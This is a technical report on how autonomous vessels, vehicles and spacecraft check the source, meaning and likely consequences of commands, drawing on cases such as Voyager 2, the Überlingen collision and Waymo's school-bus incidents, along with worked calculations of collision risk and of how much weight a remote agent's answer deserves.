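# How autonomous vessels and vehicles assess the consequences of the commands they receive

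## What commands these machines receive and what it means to assess their consequences

Autonomous vessels and vehicles are ships, cars, trucks, aircraft and spacecraft that can steer themselves for at least part of a journey. People still give them commands. An owner picks the destination, a passenger changes it, someone in a control room approves a route around an obstacle, or a port asks a ship to wait. Consequence assessment means predicting what will happen if the machine carries out a command and judging whether that is acceptable. On a crewed ship or in an ordinary car, the person at the controls does this.

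NASA's Voyager 2 probe provides a simple case of the assessment going wrong. On 21 July 2023, controllers sent it a series of planned commands that inadvertently turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, according to *NASA Mission Update* (2023) from JPL, which built and runs the probe. Voyager 2 was 19.9 billion kilometres away and could no longer return data or receive commands in the normal way, including any command to turn back. Engineers had programmed it to reset its orientation several times a year, but the next reset was not due until 15 October. A ground station in Canberra sent what JPL called the equivalent of an interstellar "shout", telling the probe to turn its antenna to Earth. The signal took 18.5 hours to arrive, and controllers learned that it had worked on 4 August, 37 hours after sending it.

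The commands came from authorized people, and the probe carried them out. The turn damaged nothing, but it cut off the channel normally used to correct mistakes. The scheduled reset was a good safeguard because it needed no message from Earth.

### What counts as a command

A command is any order, route, permission or answer from outside the machine that changes what it does next. Some companies would dispute so wide a definition. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US Senator Edward Markey that the remote staff who support Aurora's driverless trucks can give only "information or advice", which the truck acts on only if and when it can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) makes the same distinction between advice and control for its robotaxis. The distinction matters a good deal for deciding who is driving, but less for this report.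 If a truck moves because of advice and would otherwise have stayed where it was, the advice has consequences, and something or someone has to assess them.

Commands differ mainly in how much they leave the machine to work out. Five kinds cover most of the ground.

A destination or goal leaves the most. A passenger sends a robotaxi to an address, and the car finds its own way there. Remote staff can sometimes do the same: Steakley's letter to Markey for Tesla lists changing the destination or a waypoint among the things its operators may do. At sea, an owner might name only the port of arrival and let the navigation system draw up the voyage plan. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, or MASS Code, allows for systems of this sort, with the plan going to the ship's master for approval. (IMO is the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations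 agency for shipping.)

A planner ashore can also send the ship a finished route. IMO wants the system to confirm to the master that it has received the plan correctly and can validate it, and not to use the plan until the master has approved it. Cars receive routes too, though often only short ones for getting past an obstruction. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a comparison of remote-control interfaces at road works, tested three ways of sending such a route. The operator could draw a path by dragging the mouse, place single points for the system to connect, or choose from several paths that the system offered.

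A command for a single manoeuvre may come from someone outside the operation. A police officer may wave a car through a red light, or a vessel traffic service, the shore station that organises shipping in busy water, may ask a ship to slow down and let another pass. IMO calls such people third parties, including ports, pilots and persons in distress. Remote staff also send such commands. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, from the lane of a fast road onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training, according to Waymo's letter to Markey.

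When a person controls steering and speed directly, they do nearly everything. A qualified operator in a Remote Operations Centre, a control room away from the ship, can take over the rudder and engine. Tesla permits the equivalent for its robotaxis as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. The operator can take control only if the car is moving at 2 mph or less (elsewhere Steakley describes this as starting from a stationary position) and its system grants access. The speed limit is then 10 mph.

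The last kind of command, an answer to a question, differs from the others because the machine starts the exchange. A Motional robotaxi that meets unusual traffic controls stops and sends its remote staff a description of the scene and a proposed plan. A staff member approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get round a blocked pick-up area, according to Wempe's letter for Motional. On a ship, the navigation system alerts the master that conditions call for a departure from the voyage plan, and the master's reply determines what happens next. Only the person the operator has assigned to the request or, on a ship, the master should be able to answer. A "yes" approves everything in the proposed plan, including any part that the person answering did not look at.

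### Remote assistance and remote driving

Road engineers divide commands from a distance into remote assistance and remote driving. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) takes its definitions of both from SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation. In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In remote driving, a distant person does some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking, either for a whole trip or only until the difficulty has passed. *Remote Driving*, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), calls these continuous and event-based remote driving. A German ordinance that came into force on 1 December 2025 provides a legal framework for testing both on public roads.

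Classifications differ on where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins. *Introducing ROADS* counted drawing a path with the mouse as remote assistance, although an earlier classification had treated it as remote driving. The British standards body BSI (2023) includes giving the vehicle revised goals or tasks in remote assistance, but excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention. Some researchers have added a separate category, remote intervention, for acts such as releasing a vehicle to start its trip, ordering a safe stop or switching the automation off.

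Shi and colleagues propose distinguishing the control centre's commands by how the vehicle's own system processes them. This seems the most useful of the available tests for consequence assessment. If a command enters the vehicle's planning software, that software can check it before the vehicle acts on it. If the command goes almost straight to the steering, the person at the controls has to do the checking, and software can do little beyond limiting the damage, as Tesla's 10 mph cap does.

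### The limits a command can push against

Every automated system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For a robotaxi, these might be particular streets in particular weather. According to Shi and colleagues, remote staff exist because today's systems cannot handle everything a human driver can. The staff help when a vehicle reaches the edge of its domain in the middle of a trip.

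For ships, IMO applies the term to each system separately and uses "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limits of the ship as a whole. If fog takes a camera system outside its domain but the radar still works well, the ship may be able to continue within its envelope. It is then in a "degraded state" and may carry on. Otherwise, it enters a fallback state that its designers have defined beforehand. Anchoring could be one such state, and IMO wants anchoring gear that works remotely or by itself during fallback. A ship may have several fallback states, because anchoring does not work in very deep water.

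The road counterpart is the minimal risk condition, usually a stop in the safest available place. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated vehicle safety, describes it as the condition the driving system is designed to reach when circumstances exceed its abilities, and from which the vehicle can request remote assistance. A truck on a motorway might have to leave the motorway first, because stopping in a live lane is a poor option.

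In an override, a human takes control of a function from the automation. IMO also counts taking control from a remote operator, so a master on board could override a colleague ashore. It wants the means of override to be simple, immediate and independent of the system being overridden. Taking control does not give a person an understanding of the situation, but they must then assess what happens next, so IMO asks that operators get "ample time and sufficient information" before they assume responsibility.

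A command can conflict with these limits in two ways. It can send the machine outside its domain, as when a passenger picks an address on a road the car's designers did not include in that domain. Or it can leave the machine inside its domain with nowhere to fall back to, which is much harder to notice when the command arrives.

### Immediate and downstream effects

Immediate effects occur while the machine is carrying out the command, as when a ship hits a fishing boat while making an ordered turn. Downstream effects come later and result from where the command has left the machine and which options it has closed off.

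A traffic service might ask a ship travelling at 12 knots to turn to starboard to make room for a ferry. If the ship's software checks only the next three minutes of travel, it will find those 0.6 nautical miles clear and approve the turn. But the new heading could lead into a narrowing gap between a shoal and a row of anchored tankers. Ten minutes and two nautical miles later, after the ferry has passed, the ship would have too little room to turn round or stop. A check only for collisions during the turn would approve this command however good its sensors were.

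IMO covers both sorts of effect. Its definition of situational awareness includes projecting the future status of the ship and its surroundings, and it asks that an action to avoid one collision should not create another situation of intolerable risk. It also wants the system that monitors a ship's stability to be able to suggest a remedy when the approved voyage plan may take the ship past its stability limits. This allows for the possibility that a plan that was sound when the master approved it can become dangerous hours later in different sea conditions.

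Most published examples for road vehicles involve immediate effects. Waymo's letter describes a car whose remote agent suggested a path, which the car delayed taking because a cyclist was about to enter it. Wempe wrote that Motional's system evaluates its surroundings "at the moment of execution" and does not proceed if it detects, say, an object in the planned path. Such a check should detect the cyclist. But a car could also be approved to move past a parked van and end up stopped on a level crossing behind a queue of traffic. The check alone would not prevent this, because nothing obstructs the path when the car sets off.

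The Voyager 2 case is an extreme example of a command's downstream consequences. Operators can correct most bad commands by sending another. A command that cuts the link to the operator, or takes the machine somewhere with no signal, can prevent that correction, so it needs a stricter check than its immediate effects would suggest.

### Who assesses when nobody is on board

Ships and cars have traditionally had a person on board who could assess a command before following it. A ship's master who receives an odd request from a port can check the chart and the water and decline, and a driver can ignore a navigation system's advice to turn into a river. IMO acknowledges that its existing instruments are based on the assumption that a ship has at least a minimum crew on board. Without that person, the assessment falls to software or a remote operator, or it may not happen at all.

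The car companies mostly say that the job of assessing a command's consequences passes to software. In a letter to Senator Markey on behalf of May Mobility, DuPuis wrote that the onboard system must validate any suggestion from remote staff and can reject, adjust or delay it. Markey's office reports that every company it questioned claimed its system would ignore dangerous advice, but adds that a federal investigation into an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this. The companies were describing their own products to a critic, so their letters are better evidence of what they intended their systems to do than of how reliably the systems do it.

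A remote operator can judge some things that software cannot, but may have little time and a narrow view. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any moment for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The agents do not watch the cars continuously. Each one answers a request, typically within seconds, and then returns to a pool to take the next request from another car. Such brief contact may be enough to decide whether a lane is closed, but it would be unreasonable to expect the agent to work out where the car will be in five minutes.

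A command's downstream effects can go unexamined when the operator approves a plan on the assumption that the vehicle will refuse anything dangerous, while the vehicle's software checks for obstacles and treats the approval as settling everything else. For ships, IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) stresses that the master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when not on board. That establishes who must answer for a bad result, but a master ashore can still approve a plan without having looked far enough ahead.

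### The four steps of an assessment

A person or system assessing a command has four tasks. It must establish where the command came from and what it means. It must predict what will happen if the vessel or vehicle complies, and preferably also if it does not, since standing still has consequences too. It must then judge whether the predicted outcome is acceptable, and respond by carrying out, changing or refusing the command.

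The order matters because each step relies on the one before. A traffic service's request to "wait" could mean slowing down or anchoring, and if the ship's software picks the wrong meaning, even an accurate prediction will be about the wrong manoeuvre. With Voyager 2, the source was genuine and the commands were clear enough to carry out. Since JPL calls the result inadvertent, the failure was probably in prediction, and it happened on the ground before the commands were sent.

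## Establishing who sent a command, what it means and whether it is true

A command usually reaches an autonomous ship or car as a radio message. Engineers can build quick, fairly reliable checks of who sent the message, whether the sender may give this kind of command, and whether the contents make sense and still apply. Working out what the sender meant is much harder, and finding out whether what the sender said is true is harder still.

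### Checking the message

Authentication establishes that a message comes from the sender it names and that nobody has altered it on the way. May Mobility requires mutual TLS authentication, according to DuPuis. The vehicle and the control centre each hold a certificate, a digital document signed by an authority that both trust, and each proves to the other that it has the secret key belonging to its certificate. They then agree on fresh keys for the session, which they use to encrypt messages and detect tampering. Authentication has to be mutual because a car that didn't verify the control centre's identity could accept commands from anyone able to impersonate it.

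A secure link identifies the computer that sent a command, but not the person using it. Waymo and Tesla therefore require remote staff to log in with a physical security device as well as their other credentials. An intruder could still take over a workstation after an honest login, and IMO's MASS Code has rules on compromised control centres as well as on authenticated sources. Some senders, such as a traffic service speaking on an open marine radio channel or a uniformed police officer waving at a car, can offer no cryptographic proof of who they are. Road rules treat orders from emergency services separately.

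The next check is whether the sender may give this particular command. Waymo gives each agent's account access only to the functions for which the agent has passed a test, and agents have no access to the systems that enforce this, according to McNamara's letter to Markey for Waymo. An agent certified only to judge whether a car's interior is clean can't suggest a path around a fallen tree. Authority can also depend on the state of the vehicle. Tesla checks the connection quality and the health of the car's systems before the car accepts any command, and may withhold some functions in some situations. Aurora goes further and designs its trucks without remote steering, braking or acceleration, so even an intruder with perfectly forged operator credentials couldn't use them to control the truck in these ways.

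Format and range checks catch impossible commands, such as a heading of 400 degrees or a waypoint on dry land. They are worse at catching plausible mistakes. If a planner sends a ship a speed of 12, meaning knots, and the receiving software reads it as metres per second, the ship will try to make about 23 knots. Many ships can go that fast, so a simple range check would let the command through. Stating the unit in the message prevents this error, but a waypoint a mile from the right one may still pass every format and range check.

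A command can also be too old. An attacker might record a genuine message and send it again later, so secure protocols number their messages or give them an expiry time. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands as well as unauthorized ones. More often, a genuine command arrives late, after the scene has changed. Waymo puts the median one-way delay between car and agent at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A cyclist at 5 metres per second covers 0.75 metres in the shorter time and 1.25 metres in the longer. But the whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and respond, takes "a matter of seconds", according to McNamara, and in five seconds the cyclist would cover 25 metres.

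This makes the argument over network delay seem slightly misplaced, at least for remote assistance. Senator Markey's office found average one-way delays from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies and worried that each had set its own limit. It cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that nobody has established the equivalent figure for remote assistance. That delay matters a great deal when a person is steering a car, but when they are answering a question, how old the picture is by the time they answer matters more. A car could attach the time of the picture to each request and discard the answer if the relevant part of the scene has changed since.

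### Acknowledging a command

A sender also needs to know what happened to the command. The US Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture (UMAA) offers one way to find out. MITRE's *A Low-Cost Solution for the U.S. Navy's Unmanned Maritime Autonomy Architecture Compliance* describes it as a common framework for uncrewed vessels, intended to let equipment and software from different suppliers work together. An overview by PEO USC (2024), the Navy's programme office for uncrewed vessels and small warships, lists example services that programs could reach over a shared data connection. Most of those that move the vessel have a matching status service. Thruster Control is paired with Thruster Status, and there are similar pairs for hovering, drifting, keeping station and following a racetrack pattern. GPS has only a status service because it reports a position and moves nothing.

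When control and status are separate, a program that has ordered a vessel to keep station can check what the vessel is actually doing. An acknowledgement alone is a poor substitute because it could mean that the vessel has received the command, accepted it, or finished carrying it out. An operator who takes "received" to mean "done" may believe a ship is holding position while it drifts towards a shoal with a failed thruster. Knowing why a command failed also helps the sender decide what to do next. The sender should resend a command that expired, ask someone authorized to send one that was unauthorized, and choose a different command if the thruster has failed.

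When an acknowledgement is lost, the sender may naturally repeat a command that has already been carried out. Tesla's remote staff can "nudge" a car a short distance forwards or backwards. If the car carries out a nudge but its reply is lost, a second nudge moves it twice as far as the operator intended. Giving each command its own number lets the car recognise the repeat and reply without moving again. Another solution is to name a destination instead of a distance, so that repeating the command doesn't move a car that is already there.

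### Two valid orders that conflict

Two commands can pass all of these checks and still contradict each other. On 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany after the crew of one received opposite orders from an air traffic controller and from equipment in their cockpit. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigators (BFU), reconstructs the sequence to the second.

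A Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels were both flying at about 36,000 feet, controlled from Zurich. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works independently of controllers on the ground. It first warns pilots of nearby traffic, then, if the danger grows, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to climb or descend. The systems on two aircraft coordinate their advisories so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

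Both crews heard the traffic warning at 21:34:42. Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. He was still finishing this transmission, which took almost eight seconds, when TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed theirs. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend. The copilot, who had no official function on the flight, pointed out that their advisory was to climb, and the pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

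Nobody on the Tupolev had acknowledged the controller's order aloud. He repeated it at 21:35:03, interrupting the crew's discussion, and this time they acknowledged it at once. He then told them about traffic at their two o'clock, ahead and to the right, but the other aircraft was on their left. At 21:35:19 the Boeing's crew radioed Zurich that they were descending too, and five seconds later TCAS issued an instruction for the Tupolev to increase its climb. The Tupolev was still descending when the aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the first order to climb.

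Checking the sender would not have helped here, because the controller was genuine, had authority over the aircraft and gave an order that the crew understood. BFU identified two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late to ensure the required separation, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. It also faulted the TCAS rules, which it found incomplete and partly contradictory, and the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years tolerated having a single controller at work during quiet nights. The crew had about half a minute to decide whether the controller or TCAS took precedence, a question regulators had left unresolved for years.

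FlightGlobal reported the BFU's view that the only correct procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it, even against a controller's instructions. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization amended its rules in November 2003 to give an advisory precedence over a controller's order. The rule makes sense because TCAS coordinates advisories between aircraft, so a pilot who obeys the controller instead may turn towards another aircraft whose pilot is obeying TCAS. A controller's wider view of the traffic is usually an advantage, but the controller in this case could not see that the two systems had already determined which aircraft would climb.

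An autonomous ship or car needs the same sort of ranking in advance, based on which source has the best and most recent information about the matter at hand rather than on seniority. The onboard system will often have the best information about an imminent collision, while port staff are more likely to know that a berth has closed. The ship or car should also notify the sender it has overruled which order it is following, preferably sooner than the Boeing's crew did.

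### Turning words into a command

Spoken and written orders need interpreting because steering software can't act on a sentence. The interpreting software transcribes any speech, then extracts the action, its object, and any amounts or conditions. "Slow to six knots until the ferry is clear" becomes a speed of six knots and an end condition, which the software must turn into something measurable, perhaps a distance between the two ships. Finally, it has to match the words to real things, in this case by deciding which vessel on its radar is "the ferry".

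The controller's "2 o'clock" shows how this last part can fail. The crew understood the phrase, but it did not match the position of the aircraft they were looking at. Software could catch such an error by comparing the description with its own sensor data. If a traffic service mentions a ferry to starboard and the only ferry on the radar is to port, the software should query the order. Assuming that the service meant that ferry would be unwise, because the radar may have missed another one.

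Other orders are ambiguous even when everyone sees the same scene. A traffic service's "wait" could correspond to at least four UMAA services: hovering, drifting, keeping station or following a racetrack pattern. The software might work out which is meant from context, because drifting is risky near a shoal and a large ship may be unable to hover. If more than one meaning remains possible, the software can check whether they start with the same action. Most of these start with slowing down, so the ship could slow down while asking the traffic service what it wants. This works only if slowing down is safe, and a ship with another close behind it may have to ask first.

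The traditional way to clear up an ambiguous order is to read it back to the sender, and this works best when the machine reads back its interpretation. If a vessel told to wait replies "Reducing to four knots and holding north of the buoy until the ferry passes" instead of just "Waiting", the traffic service can correct any misunderstanding. Software that reads its surroundings can also mistake text on a sign, a screen or the side of a van for an instruction addressed to it.

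### Waymo's remote assistance

An answer to a machine's own question needs checking as much as any other command, and Waymo's remote assistance consists largely of such answers.

According to McNamara, a Waymo car sends a request when more context might help it in an ambiguous situation, even if it could confidently proceed without any. The system passes the request to an available agent with the right certification. In the vast majority of cases, the car resolves the question itself before the agent replies. For every software release, Waymo tests that its cars refuse unsafe path suggestions.

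Waymo judges its agents on correctness and handling time, retrains them every six months and withdraws their certification immediately after a mistake. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme, including its training, and confirmed that it followed the AVSC consortium's guidance on remote assistance. An audit of this sort shows that Waymo follows its procedures but not how often agents give wrong answers, and Waymo's letter to Markey gives no figure either.

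Advice from a remote agent can amount to an order in practice. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in the traffic lane. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The car went there and stayed until the police came.

In a letter for Zoox, Nalevanko extends the companies' usual assurance about bad advice to stale information, claiming that the car will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". This is plausible for a suggested path, which the car can check against what its sensors detect. The assurance is weaker for a question of fact, such as whether a light is flashing, because the car may be asking when its own view of the light has left it uncertain. It would then have no reliable observation to check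 the answer against.

### The school bus in Austin

A Waymo car in Austin, Texas, got a wrong answer from a remote agent shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based partly on video. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo, which was empty and coming the other way, stopped for the bus, as Texas law requires. It then sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

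Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the agent answered. Shepardson reported for Reuters in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question to the agent. NTSB gives the order of events but does not make this connection. If the car's software took the other drivers' behaviour as a sign that the signals were off, it relied on weak evidence. Waymo's safety chief, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, put violations by human drivers around Austin's school buses at more than 10,000 a year before the school district reduced them.

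Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information, and why the car followed the advice. Neither the licence nor the connection seems likely to explain much. Waymo's agents without US licences work in the Philippines, and this one was in Michigan. The stop arms were out when the car stopped and still out when it passed, so even a picture a few seconds old should have shown them.

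The wording of the question may have contributed. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that it was another kind of bus, that the signals were off, or that the agent could not see any signals. None of these necessarily means it is safe to go. Two separate questions, each with "can't tell" as a possible answer, would have given the car more information. The agent may also have misread the scene, in which case better wording would have helped less.

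Waymo had already corrected a different fault in how its cars responded to school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, says that cars which had stopped or were stopping for a bus sometimes drove on because the software classified them as blocking the bus. The report traces this to a change in how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In effect, the software inferred a request to move and gave it priority over an explicit signal to stop. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025 so that remaining stationary for active signals would take precedence over getting out of the way. But this rule applies only while the software classifies the signals as active, and a wrong answer can change that classification.

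The incidents continued, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reported that NTSB had added one from 25 March 2026 to its investigation. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened a new inquiry in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo had said in January that its performance had materially improved since the update and that it was safer around school buses than human drivers. The number of later incidents that involved a remote agent is not public. By September 2026 NTSB had published only its preliminary account of the January case, which it still listed as under investigation. It expected the whole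 inquiry to take 12 to 14 months, which would mean a final report in early 2027.

### How far to trust a "No"

A car that already has good evidence should not let one contrary answer settle the matter. Suppose, for illustration, that agents are wrong 5% of the time when asked whether a bus's signals are active, and that a car is already 90% sure they are. In 1,000 such situations, the signals would be active in 900 and off in 100. Agents would wrongly answer "No" in 45 of the 900 and correctly answer "No" in 95 of the 100. The signals would therefore be active in 45 of the 140 situations where the car heard "No", or 32%.

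This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(active | "No") = (0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.045 / 0.140 ≈ 0.32

If the car starts out 99% sure that the signals are active, the same "No" from an agent who is right 95% of the time still leaves an 84% chance that they are. This case is plausible because Waymo's cars may ask for help even when they could confidently proceed. For a single "No" to bring the chance down from 99% to 1%, agents could be wrong only about once in 10,000 answers.

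If there is a 32% chance that the bus's signals are on, the car should wait. A needless wait would briefly delay the car and annoy the drivers behind it, but driving past a bus whose signals are on could kill a child. Going would be better only if a needless wait were at least about half as bad as passing an active bus, which it plainly isn't. Waiting also lets the car collect more evidence, since the bus will eventually retract its stop arms and move off.

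Asking a second agent can help a lot. If it also answers "No" and the two agents make their mistakes independently, the chance that the signals are active falls from 32% to about 2% (or from 84% to 22% for the car that began at 99%). But both agents may well be looking at the same video. If half of all wrong answers come from pictures poor enough to mislead any agent, the chance after two "No"s is about 20% for the first car, ten times what it would calculate by assuming independence. The car would do better to send the second agent a view from another camera, or to wait for the glare to pass and send a new picture.

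The calculation makes other assumptions that could be wrong. It assumes that the car's 90% is accurate, although a system that reports 90% may be right more or less often than that. It assumes that agents are equally likely to err in either direction, when an agent who can't make out a signal may tend to answer "No". It also assumes that a 5% error rate measured across all questions applies to this one. Cars refer confusing scenes to agents, and the glare or awkward angle that confused the car may confuse the person too. If agents were wrong 20% of the time about active signals in such scenes, and still 5% of the time about inactive ones, a "No" would leave the first car with a 65% chance that the signals were on.

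## Predicting what will happen if the command is carried out

Once software has established who sent a command and what it means, it must predict what would happen if the ship or car carried it out. It needs the ship or car's current position, heading, speed and rate of turn, and for a ship also its load and how deep it sits in the water. A motion model uses equations to calculate the next state from the current one and the control settings. A map or chart supplies the lanes, depths and shoals, and sensors supply the positions and velocities of other traffic, each with a margin of error. The software also needs the command itself, including when it takes effect and what ends it.

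A prediction should include several possible futures and some measure of how uncertain they are. An order to leave a channel might be harmless in 95 of 100 predicted futures and put the ship aground in the other five. Software that predicts only the most likely future would miss the groundings. Ships' officers made simpler predictions on paper long before software could make them.

### An order to turn east

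Suppose a ship is heading north at 10 knots. Another ship, 3 nautical miles to the east and 2 to the south, is also heading north, at 8 knots. A traffic service orders the faster ship to turn due east (090°).

Officers describe an encounter like this by its closest approach: how long until the ships are nearest to each other, and how far apart they will be then. Let x and y be the distances east and north from the ordered ship to the other one, and let u and w be the other ship's velocity east and north relative to the ordered ship. If both ships hold their course and speed, the time t to the closest approach and the distance d at that moment are

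t = −(xu + yw) / (u² + w²)

d = √((x + ut)² + (y + wt)²)

The first formula gives the time when the distance stops shrinking and starts to grow. On the present course, x = 3, y = −2, u = 0 and w = 8 − 10 = −2, so t = −4/4 = −1 hour. The negative time means the ships were closest an hour ago. They are now 3.6 miles apart and separating at about 1.1 knots.

After the turn, u = 0 − 10 = −10 and w = 8. This gives t = 46/164 = 0.28 hours, or about 17 minutes, and d = 0.31 nautical miles, about 580 metres. Before the turn, the ships are moving apart, so a collision alarm that works from present courses would give no warning. To assess the order, the software has to use the ordered course in the formulas instead of the actual one.

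The calculation treats the ships as points and assumes that the ordered ship turns instantly and both speeds stay constant. A real ship keeps moving forward while it turns. If this one follows a quarter circle with a radius of 0.3 miles, it takes almost three minutes to reach 090° and ends up 0.3 miles further north, so the other ship has further to go to finish crossing ahead. The closest approach shrinks to 0.19 miles. Ships also lose speed in a turn, which helps in this case. The table shows how much the result changes when one factor is varied at a time.

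| Case | Closest approach, counted from the order | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The ship stays on its present course | 60 minutes earlier | 3.00 miles |
| It turns instantly to 090° | 17 minutes | 0.31 miles |
| It turns along a quarter circle | 18 minutes | 0.19 miles |
| It turns instantly and slows to 9 knots | 18 minutes | 0.50 miles |
| It turns instantly, but the other ship is making 7 knots | 18 minutes | 0.08 miles |
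| It turns instantly, but the other ship is making 9 knots | 16 minutes | 0.52 miles |
| It turns instantly, but 12 minutes late | 30 minutes | 0 (collision) |

An error of one knot in the other ship's speed can turn a predicted pass at 0.31 miles into a very near miss, so software that reports only "0.31 miles" makes the prediction look much more certain than it is. The last row shows why the age of a command matters. Whether any of these distances would be acceptable depends partly on the collision rules.

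The closest approach also makes it easy to rank several ships at once. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes a simulated ship that computes both numbers and the closing speed for every ship around it. It then picks the ship that poses the highest risk and responds with half throttle and a fixed turn to starboard. A fixed turn needs the same assessment as an order from outside, because turning away from one ship may bring the vessel closer to another.

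### Simulating a few likely futures

The ship calculation assumes that every vessel keeps its current speed and direction, which engineers call constant-velocity prediction. This method takes little computation, and it works better for cars than one might expect. Qu, Chen and Labi (2026) tried it in *Jev with Foresight* on a simulated car that takes commands from a passenger in ordinary language. Every half second, the car chooses one of five actions: change lane to the left, change lane to the right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. For each available action, the software predicts the next two seconds and condenses the result into a short phrase such as "COLLISION within 1.5 s". A decision model then chooses the safe action that best fits the passenger's request.

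In one case, replayed from recorded traffic, the passenger asked to move left while a car was coming up in the lane to the left at 18 metres per second. When the same decision model was given a written description of the scene without predictions, the vehicle turned at once and collided 0.95 seconds later. With predictions, it waited 1.5 seconds and then moved left.

In 500 simulated trials of merging traffic, the collision rate was 26.0% without predictions, 2.8% with predictions that assumed other vehicles would keep a constant velocity, and 2.4% with a learned predictor. In traffic replayed from recordings of two Californian freeways, the rates were 48.2%, 1.8% and 2.8% respectively. The two predictors differed by only a handful of trials, which may well be chance. Using either predictor reduced collisions far more, but the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit, because without predictions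 a language-based model had to judge speeds and gaps from text. A collision rate of 2% when merging would be intolerable in a real car, and the simulated car had the advantage of the exact position of every other vehicle.

The constant-velocity predictor did worse when the passenger asked to stop. It assumes that the car behind will keep its speed, so it can predict a rear-end collision if the car brakes. In the merging trials, it predicted danger from slowing down in 36% of the decisions made under a stop command, against 9% for the learned predictor, and the car stopped in 90 of 100 cases instead of all 100. On a simulated roundabout, the car took 8.3 seconds to stop instead of 2.2. A predictor that overestimates the danger from other drivers can therefore make a car slow to obey a safe command.

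Adding more futures helps with this, since the car behind can brake in some of them, but the check still covers only the futures that the software tries. Qu and colleagues considered an action by a second automated car only if its predicted probability was at least 20%, which leaves out a move with a 15% chance. Random sampling can also miss unlikely outcomes. If an outcome has a probability of 1%, there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that it won't appear in a sample of 100 futures.

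### Learned world models

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how a scene changes depending on what a vehicle does next. Qu and colleagues' model is a small one that predicts the movements of nearby vehicles. Unlike a predictor that assumes constant velocity, it can learn how drivers react to one another. In simulation, its predicted positions after two seconds were typically off by 0.29 metres, compared with 1.07 metres when constant velocity was assumed.

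Other world models generate video of what the car's camera would show. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes a model that produces camera and lidar images for simulated drives. *SafeDriveVLA* (2026) deals more directly with commands. Its world model predicts the likely consequences of an action chosen to follow a navigation instruction.

Recordings of ordinary driving almost never end in a crash, which biases the models trained on them. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison took 100 videos of real collisions and gave two published models, Vista and GEM, the view from half a second before impact and the path the car actually took. Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 cases and GEM in 12. In the other videos, most often the car with the camera left its prescribed path or the gap to the other vehicle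 stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle faded out of the picture. A planner relying on such a model could approve a command that leads to a crash.

The researchers then trained their own model on videos of accidents and routine driving, and it generated the collision in 86 of the 100 cases. The training and test accidents were different videos from the same collection, so the model may do worse on crashes filmed elsewhere. It also generated a collision in 8% of uneventful clips from that collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On a separate set of routine drives, no model exceeded 1%. Even a 1% rate would be a nuisance in a car that made two predictions a second, because the car would falsely predict a collision every 50 seconds on average.

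A small test with a real van gave similar results. A person drove the van towards a pedestrian dummy in six trials, and the researchers afterwards used each model to choose between braking and driving on. Once the dummy had begun to cross, Vista's predictions favoured braking in 30% of decisions and the new model's in all of them. Before the dummy began to cross, the new model's predictions favoured braking needlessly in 10% of decisions. Neither model controlled the van, and Vista is a research system from 2024, so these results don't show how the models in commercial robotaxis behave.

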